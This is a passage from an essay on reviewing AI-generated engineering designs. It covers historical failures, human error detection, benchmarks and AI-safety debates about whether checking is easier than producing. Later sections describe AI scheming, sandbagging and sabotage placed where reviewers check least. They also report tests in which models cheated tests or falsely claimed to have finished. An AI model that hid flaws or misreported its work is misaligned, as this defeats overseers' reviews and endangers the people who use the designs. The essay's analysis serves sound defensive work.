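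| Princeton radio chips | Neural network and search | Measurements on finished chips | Far, in layout |

Most AI designs for larger structures have not been built. In 2023 Noah Bagazinski and Faez Ahmed of MIT published ShipGen, a model related to AI image generators that produces the outline of a ship's hull. They judged its hulls by calculated drag and capacity, neither of which would have revealed the weakness in the *MOL Comfort*'s bottom plates.

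### Testing the agents

Researchers also test AI systems on standard sets of engineering tasks. DesignQA (2024), from MIT, used the rules of a student racing-car competition to test whether models could find a relevant rule and decide whether a design complied with it. The models often could not find the rule, and they misread drawings. EngDesign (2025) scored designs by running them in a simulator, and the best models failed most of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, so both results are out of date.

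Newer benchmarks are closer to engineers' daily work. *EngiWorld* (2026) contains 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs. In some, an agent has to work from engineering drawings, and in others it has to improve a design within set limits. The agent gets the same feedback as an engineer, such as rendered images and reports of broken design rules.

*StructureClaw* (2026) includes a structural engineering benchmark that covers building a model of a structure, analysing it, checking the result against a design code and writing the report. It scores each stage separately, so a good report cannot hide a bad structural model. Some tasks leave out information the agent needs, and the correct response is to ask for it instead of running the analysis. This is useful to test because some AI models continue with a wrong set-up.

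These benchmarks need correct answers, so their designers have to decide in advance which loads and limits to include. An agent could get full marks on a bridge like Tacoma Narrows by reproducing the accepted calculation for a steady wind. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can apply existing rules, but weak evidence that it would notice when a rule is missing.

### How many errors do human checkers find?

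People also miss many errors. In a study published in 1999, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii asked students to check a spreadsheet containing planted errors. Students working alone found 63 per cent of them, and groups of three found 83 per cent. If the members of a group had missed errors independently, each missing 37 per cent, the group would have found about 95 per cent (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that people often miss the same errors, so adding reviewers with similar training helps less than this calculation implies.

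Experts do not necessarily do better. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* found about three of the nine major errors the researchers had put into each test paper. Short training helped only slightly. But reviewing a medical paper is different from checking a structural design, and these reviewers had no calculation to repeat.

Checking the finished structure has similar limits. In 2001 the US Federal Highway Administration published a study of 49 bridge inspectors from state transport departments. When the inspectors examined welds with signs of cracks, they correctly identified those signs only about 4 per cent of the time. Some of them looked from too far away.

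Nuclear engineers have used a more optimistic figure. In their 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann suggest assuming that a checker with written instructions misses about one error in ten. That is an expert estimate for routine tasks, in which the checker knows what a correct result looks like.

In all of these studies, a competent checker could have recognised the errors. Somebody who overlooked flutter would not have found it by checking the arithmetic more carefully. The detection rates in these experiments are therefore probably higher than the rate at which reviewers would catch a failure mechanism that their review leaves out.

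### Judging a proposal that nobody has tried

Few researchers have measured how well people or AI systems judge an idea before anyone tests it. The nearest evidence comes from AI safety research, not engineering. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared AI models with experienced researchers at choosing the better of two research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60 per cent of pairs. Other human researchers did so in an estimated 77 per cent.

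With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right, and guessing would do that badly less than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question and too little to whether the idea is good.

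Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The researchers think future models could close the gap with humans.

The human figure is also less impressive than it looks. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards, they agreed on 68 per cent of the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised agreement to 77 per cent.

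In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the models, unlike the humans, had no chance to discuss their judgements. One of the researchers accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of people after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Both objections are reasonable, and more time might help both people and models. A more serious limit is that nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. The labels record only which proposal the experts preferred, so the 77 per cent figure measures agreement with the experts, not accuracy.

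AI systems do much better when they can try things out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose which experiments to run, another AI system ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed about 43 per cent as much computing as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score. That figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 23 to 87 per cent, but the model cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

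The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they do not isolate the effect of feedback. Still, the stent agent fits the same pattern, since it improved its design by reading simulation results. An agent can easily get such feedback for a stent or a radio chip, but for a long bridge it would have to rely on models and calculation, as Moisseiff did.

### Who answers for the design?

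In most fields, the same rules apply whether a design was made by a person or by software. A person or company has to take responsibility for the design, and software suppliers generally disclaim liability for the results in their licences.

American states require a licensed professional engineer to seal the plans for most public structures. The engineer must be in "responsible charge" of the work, which means directing it and not merely signing the plans. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics also forbids engineers to sign plans in subjects in which they lack competence.

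In 2024, the society's ethics board considered a hypothetical case in which an engineer used AI software to produce design documents and gave them only a high-level review. The documents had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local rules required. The board did not object to using the software, but it found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly said in a policy statement that year that AI cannot be accountable and cannot replace an engineer's judgement. Neither the board's opinion nor the policy statement explains how an engineer should check a design that software has produced.

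Some reviews are already stricter for more complex structures. For bridges on British trunk roads, the standard *CG 300* lets an engineer from the design team check a simple bridge but requires a separate organisation to check the most complex ones. The level of checking depends on the structure, so an AI-generated bridge of an ordinary type would get the usual check for that type.

Medical regulators rely more on testing. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of permanent metal stents to test them through the equivalent of ten years of heartbeats, or about 380 million cycles at 72 beats a minute. By contrast, a company can generally fire a rocket engine on the ground without outside approval of its design, as long as the test site is safe.

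Most of what aviation regulators have written about AI concerns systems that operate in an aircraft or assist pilots and controllers. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends introducing such systems gradually, starting where a failure would do less harm. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because people must remain responsible. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. These documents address a different danger from a badly designed wing, because a neural network that steers an aircraft can make a new mistake on any flight, while an AI-designed wing rib is an ordinary piece of metal once it is made.

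The existing rules apply to the rib. The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft meets the airworthiness requirements and certify this to the regulator. In Europe, its design organisation must also have someone other than the author verify the evidence. If an AI agent proposed a rib unlike any the company had tested, EASA's guidance would class it as a new structure, which typically needs a test up to the full required load.

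## What do these cases imply for reviewing AI-generated designs?

The cases suggest that approval by reading and simulation is weak evidence that a design well beyond precedent is safe. This matters for AI because AI may produce many such designs quickly. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reviewers check a design against the failure mechanisms on their list.
2. A design beyond precedent can fail through a mechanism that is missing from the list.
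3. AI may produce such designs faster and in greater numbers than people do.
4. So approval by reading and simulation is weaker evidence for many AI-generated designs than for the familiar ones that reviewers are used to.

Even a careful, well-intentioned AI could produce a design with flaws that appear only in service. The designers of the Comet and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge were experienced and honest, and their designs had such flaws.

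### What a review on paper misses

A more thorough procedure still depends on a list. In a hazard analysis, engineers go through an aircraft piece by piece and ask what would happen if each piece leaked, jammed or overheated. McCormick and colleagues point out that this can reveal only the dangers the engineers can imagine. Before a Boeing 737 lost both engines in a storm near New Orleans in 1988, engineers did not know that hail behaves differently from rain inside a jet engine. Before a Boeing 777 landed short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008, they did not know that ice in fuel is especially troublesome within a certain temperature range.

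A reviewer who only reads the design and simulates it also lacks the open-ended tests that can reveal a failure mechanism nobody listed, and may not know how much spare strength the design has against such a failure.

As an invented but plausible example, suppose that 10 per cent of designs well beyond precedent have a serious hidden flaw, which is within the rough range estimated earlier, and that a review on paper catches a fifth of these flaws. Out of 1,000 such designs, reviewers would stop 20 of the 100 flawed ones and approve the other 80, along with the 900 sound ones. About 8 per cent of the approved designs would still be flawed, only slightly less than the 10 per cent before review. If a physical test caught four-fifths of the flaws instead, about 2 per cent of the approved designs would be flawed.

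Suppose that only one familiar design in 1,000 has such a flaw. After the same review on paper, the risk that an approved familiar design has the flaw is below one in 1,000. That is about a hundredth of the risk for the approved novel design, though both designs have the same certificate.

### Does AI go beyond precedent?

AI-generated designs can stay well within precedent. LEAP 71's bell-nozzle engines are of a familiar size and type, and the agent that redesigned a stent started from an existing one. A model that has learned from past designs will tend to produce similar ones unless someone rewards it for doing otherwise. If an AI system designs an ordinary road bridge by following standard practice, the argument gives no special reason to distrust the design.

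Optimisers are more likely than human designers to depart from precedent. Human designers stay close to it partly out of habit and partly because they know the formulas for familiar shapes and suppliers stock familiar sizes. None of this limits an optimiser unless someone writes it into the instructions.

The speed of AI design would matter even if AI designs were no more novel than human ones. The Comet that crashed off Elba had been in service for about 20 months. An AI system that produced one new aircraft design a month would have produced about 20 more in that time, and all of them might rest on the same mistaken belief about fatigue. Airliner manufacturers mostly avoid this problem by changing their designs slowly, a habit that Downer calls "innovative restraint".

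The claim that AI will produce many designs beyond precedent is therefore the least certain part of the argument. It depends on what customers ask for and how much they will pay for a lighter or cheaper structure. Some AI-generated radio chips already go beyond precedent, but AI-generated bridges and ships do not yet.

### How an optimiser removes margin

An optimiser tends to remove a margin if its simulator does not account for the margin's benefits. Suppose an engineer is designing a pressure cabin and the simulator checks only strength, which requires a skin at least 0.7 mm thick. The engineer chooses 1 mm because suppliers stock that size and thinner sheet dents easily. An optimiser set to minimise weight under the same check chooses 0.7 mm and saves 30 per cent of the skin's weight.

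Both cabins pass in the simulator. But the stress in the skin is inversely proportional to its thickness, so it is 1.43 times as high in the cabin with the thinner skin. If cracks grow with the fifth power of stress, as in Withey's formula for the Comet, they grow about six times as fast in that cabin. It would last about 10,000 flights if the thicker one lasted 60,000. The engineer had not considered fatigue either, but had left an extra 0.3 mm of metal for unrelated reasons, which also slowed crack growth.

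Leon Moisseiff replaced 25-foot trusses with 8-foot girders in the design of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge because, under deflection theory, the deeper trusses added little. An AI optimiser can make similar reductions to every dimension of a structure in an afternoon.

Searching among many designs adds a further bias, because the design with the best score is often one that the simulator has overrated. Suppose the candidates' true strengths vary by about 5 per cent around their average and the simulator's errors are about as large. If the optimiser picks the best of 10 candidates, the simulator will overstate the winner's strength by about 5 per cent on average. With 1,000 candidates, the average overstatement is about 11 per cent.

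A safety factor of 1.5 easily covers an 11 per cent error, but it may not cover the error from a simulator that leaves out a whole mechanism. A wide search is also more likely to find designs affected by such an omission, because they can look unusually light for their strength.

Human scoring can have the same effect. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers find it easiest to stop the software from reporting errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers train AI systems that do safety research on human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice. The same would apply to a design system trained on reviewers'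 verdicts.

Engineers can restore some margin with rules, such as requiring a minimum thickness or keeping stress a quarter below the permitted limit. These rules add weight and help only against failure mechanisms that depend on thickness or stress.

### What a widely read reviewer could add

The best argument for AI review is that some of the knowledge missing in the historical cases already existed in another field. A bridge engineer in 1938 was unlikely to have read the aircraft literature on flutter. An AI reviewer could easily compare every new design with known failures in neighbouring fields. In 1938, it might have flagged the similarity between a light, flexible bridge deck in wind and an aircraft wing.

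A reviewer who knows about two subjects may still fail to connect them, and there is little evidence on how reliably AI systems make such connections for designs whose failures they have not read about. An AI reviewer could also raise too many doubts. Officials set aside the one formal reservation about the width of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's deck, and they would probably give even less attention to a list of 50 reservations about every bridge.

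A reviewer's doubt about a design is much more useful if the reviewer also proposes a cheap test that would settle it, such as a wind tunnel test of a model of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge deck, because the engineers would then not have to trust the reviewer.

The main argument against relying on AI review is that the reviewer may miss the same flaws as the generator, especially if they are copies of one model or learned from the same data. Human institutions have this problem too. Downer notes that the flood defences of the Fukushima nuclear plant rested on an estimate of the largest likely earthquake offshore, and that regulators assessed the defences with models built on the same estimate. Their check therefore could not have exposed the error in the estimate.

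Having separate authors does not guarantee independent errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Suppose that all copies of an AI reviewer miss the same 10 per cent of flaws, and that each copy also misses 20 per cent of the rest by chance. One reviewer would then miss 28 per cent of all flaws and two would miss about 14 per cent. Ten would still miss about 10 per cent, and adding more copies could not bring the figure below that. A project team that assumed the reviewers were independent would believe that ten of them had missed almost nothing.

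Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to be more alike in this way than human researchers are, because the systems share training methods as well as data. They also expect AI systems to make "alien" mistakes that do not resemble human ones. This partly favours mixed teams, since a person and an AI system may overlook different things, but people also find unfamiliar mistakes harder to recognise.

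A reviewer from another profession may help more than another copy of the AI that produced the design. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* described aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers were checking the automation against its specification, and researchers who studied pilots' behavior had to point out that a crew can misunderstand what the automation is doing.

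### Is checking easier than producing?

The value of a review depends partly on whether checking the work is easier than producing it. AI researchers have argued about this for years because they hope to let AI systems do difficult work that people then check.

Some tasks are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the examples of a sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and a large website, which takes a team years to build but anyone can quickly see is working.

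Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that people will not be able to check a highly capable AI's most important plans. Those plans would be valuable because they relied on things people did not know. If people could foresee all of a plan's effects, he argued, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. He compared this to showing a correct air conditioner design to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not see why the air came out cold because the design depends on physics that nobody then knew.

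A reviewer in 1938 could have studied accurate drawings of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge without seeing the flaw that would make it fall.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When readers asked for examples, he mentioned physics theories, software and computer chips. He thought it was completely clear that verifying that someone has built a good chip is much easier than building one, if the checker can run experiments on it. He thought the same was almost certainly true of judging a chip's design and manufacturing process, but he had less first-hand experience of that.

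Bridge review is in the category Christiano was less sure about. Reviewers have drawings and calculations, but nobody can experiment on the bridge before people have paid for it.

Wentworth objected that in many fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, which takes expertise. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a simple fusion generator. The generator works as promised and people share the plans online, but the design can easily be turned into a bomb, which nobody had asked about. The Tacoma reviewers likewise did not ask whether the deck could twist.

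Wentworth also gave an example from computer science, where it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. So checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. Christiano answered that a checker does not have to accept arbitrary work. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is barely over six inches, you can ask for a taller pile.

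A reviewer who cannot tell whether a slender deck is safe can ask for a stiffer one, and the answer may then be obvious. This is good engineering practice, though the owner gives up some of the savings the new design offered. It fails if everyone believes that a borderline design is well inside the limit, as the 1938 reviewers did.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how good a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if a missed error meant death. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful. Such a chance may be enough for a rocket engine on a test stand, but it is much too low for an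 airliner.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by Jan Leike, suggests making checking easier by having an AI system point out possible bugs. People are not very good at finding bugs in a large program, but they can judge fairly easily whether a reported bug is real. Wentworth's counterexample is a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. If one AI adviser warns that the powder will explode and another says it is part of a magic ceremony, the lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right.

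Reviewers of engineering designs are usually better placed than the lord, because they have centuries of physics to draw on and can often test a claim safely on a model. They are closer to his position when an AI system warns them about a failure mechanism that appears only after 20 years of corrosion. Wentworth makes a similar point about leaded petrol, whose harm would have shown up only in a large-scale test lasting decades.

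A distinction in Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) helps to show why both sides can find good examples. The essay separates work that people can score with a clear number, work they can check by experiment or mathematics, and "conceptual" work they can judge only by thinking about it. A single engineering design can involve all three. A computer can compare the weights of two bridges and a laboratory can test a weld, but somebody still has to judge whether the list of failure mechanisms is complete, and the historical reviews failed mainly on that judgement.

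Carlsmith is hopeful that AI systems could first automate the research that experiments can check, then use the results to improve methods for judging research that experiments can't check. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that AI safety cannot rely on trial and error, because the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe.

Engineers can usually rely on trial and error, though the errors can do harm. After the Comet, they built better airliners. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a reply to Wentworth, argues that people's choices affect whether they will be able to learn from mistakes. For example, a company has a much better chance of learning from a crack if it builds one ship of a new type and watches it for two years than if it orders a hundred at once.

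Yudkowsky complains in the 2025 version of *AGI Ruin* that AI developers look for flaws less diligently than engineers double-check an ordinary bridge. The comparison is fair for ordinary bridges, but the 1938 reviewers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge design did not check its stresses.

### Why a proof is different

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case in which checking is easier. The author writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no understanding of the proof's idea or trust in its author, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI system found the proof.

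Human review of proofs is much less reliable than checking by computer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the same theorem that a computer had checked in full.

Engineers can formally prove some properties of parts of a design, for example that a control program never issues two conflicting commands. But the proof applies only to a mathematical description of the design, and somebody has to write that description. A correct proof that the Tacoma Narrows deck would withstand a steady wind load would have left out flutter, as would a simulation of the same load.

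### What if the generator hides a flaw?

The historical cases are a poor guide to reviewing designs from an AI that deliberately conceals flaws, because the designers in those cases were not trying to deceive anyone. At most, the cases give a lower limit on how hard concealed flaws would be to catch. If honest designers can get a dangerous structure past competent reviewers, a skilled and dishonest designer could probably do so more often.

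AI researchers call it "scheming" when an AI system pursues a hidden aim. Carlsmith treats scheming separately from ordinary errors because it raises the standard a review has to meet. Reviewers would also have to allow for an AI system that does worse work than it could, or that limits its sabotage to the places people check least.

Christiano accepted that an attacker needs only one good hiding place while a defender has to search everywhere, but he argued that AI reviewers could help because a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. He said that in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, even people without special training could quickly recognise the trick after someone pointed it out. Wentworth was not reassured, because juries often judge badly between lawyers who point out flaws in each other's arguments.

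Some AI behaviour falls between honest error and scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests that developers ran earlier in 2026, using coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. Newer models have replaced both, but the results are a good reason for reviewers to rerun a generator's simulations rather than accept its account of them.

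Physical tests protect against deception better than reading a design does, because the result does not depend on the designer's explanation, but they are not a complete defence. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running, as American regulators revealed in 2015. Even in a part without software, such as a steel bracket, a designer who knows the test programme could put a weakness where the test applies no load. Reviewers can make this harder by choosing some test conditions themselves and keeping them secret until the design is final.

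### Testing a reviewer on past failures

Before a regulator relies on an AI reviewer, it should know how many real flaws the reviewer finds. Giving the reviewer the original documents for the Comet or the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and asking what could go wrong is an unreliable test, because current models were trained on accounts of both failures. A model that answers "flutter" for the bridge may be repeating those accounts instead of analysing the deck.

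Changing the names and dimensions helps only a little, since a light suspension bridge with solid girders and a very narrow deck is easy to recognise. Testers could ask the model to identify each structure and discard the cases it recognises, but a model may draw on something it has read without naming the structure.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research whose results appeared after a model's training data ends. In engineering, this would mean testing a model on designs that failed after that date. This is the cleanest method, but such failures are rare. Even at two well-documented failures a year, collecting 20 would take ten years. If a model caught 15 of the 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent.

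Testers could build a larger set in other ways:

- They could use older models whose training data ends earlier, which makes more failures available, though the results may not apply to newer models.
- They could use unpublished failures, such as those in the kind of insurers' files that Matousek and Schneider used.
- They could have one team plant flaws in realistic designs and another team try to find them with AI help, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for research papers. These flaws would be only as unfamiliar as the first team could make them.

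Any such test also needs many sound designs, because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every flaw. It should include the complete design file. If the testers select only the pages that later proved important, they use hindsight to do part of the reviewer's work.

The fairest way to score a reviewer may be by the tests it would order with a fixed budget. For the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, it would get credit for ordering a wind tunnel test of a model that could twist, even without using the word "flutter", but none for writing an excellent essay on wind and then spending the budget on testing steel samples. This scoring is closer to the purpose of a review, and it is harder to pass by reciting a famous accident.

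### What reviewers can do now

Every application for approval could begin with a statement of how far the design goes beyond precedent. For the Tacoma bridge it might have looked like this:

| Ratio | Earlier bridge for comparison | Tacoma Narrows | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span to girder depth | 209 (Bronx-Whitestone) | 350 | 67 per cent |
| Span to deck width | 47 (Golden Gate) | 72 | 53 per cent |

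The 1938 reviewers knew about the width and dismissed it, so a table alone would not have saved the bridge. It would at least have made them explain why two large jumps at once were acceptable. A person writing the table would also probably leave out the quantity that matters most, such as the deck's twisting frequency, because nobody thinks it relevant. Software can help by comparing hundreds of properties of a new design with those of earlier ones and listing every property outside their range, including those nobody asked about.

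The project's owner should then set aside money for physical tests in proportion to that distance. This matters more with AI because design costs less. When an agent can redesign a stent for $19 of language model use, a testing budget set as a fixed share of the design cost will pay for almost no testing. The money that AI saves on design could pay for a second test specimen, which de Havilland did not have.

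McCormick and colleagues advise engineers to "test maximally, not minimally" when a system is novel. They recommend testing combinations of conditions even where engineers expect no surprises, and testing further wherever a result differs from the prediction. They also recommend logging every assumption and shortcut so that someone eventually checks each one. For an AI-generated design, the log should include everything the simulator left out, because an optimiser is most likely to have removed the safety margin there.

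Limiting how a new design is first used reduces the harm from flaws that testing misses. McCormick and colleagues give the example of a pilotless crop-spraying aircraft that flies only over a field kept clear of people. Regulators let jet airliners fly routes far from airports only after their engines had a good record on routes closer to them. An AI-designed footbridge could open with instruments on its deck and a limit on how many people can be on it at once, and a new type of ship could sail with a small crew and reduced loads for its first years.

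Owners should also limit how many designs depend on the same untested assumption. If a generator produces 20 aircraft designs from one model of fatigue, the owner can test one to destruction before building the others. Inspections have to continue after the limits on first use end, because corrosion and other slow processes may not be detectable by then.

Finally, customers can decide they do not need the novelty. McCormick and colleagues advise manufacturers to stay with the familiar when a new technology offers only a modest benefit. Whoever sets a generator's scoring can include that preference, for example by scoring a design that stays within precedent above one that saves another 2 per cent of the weight.
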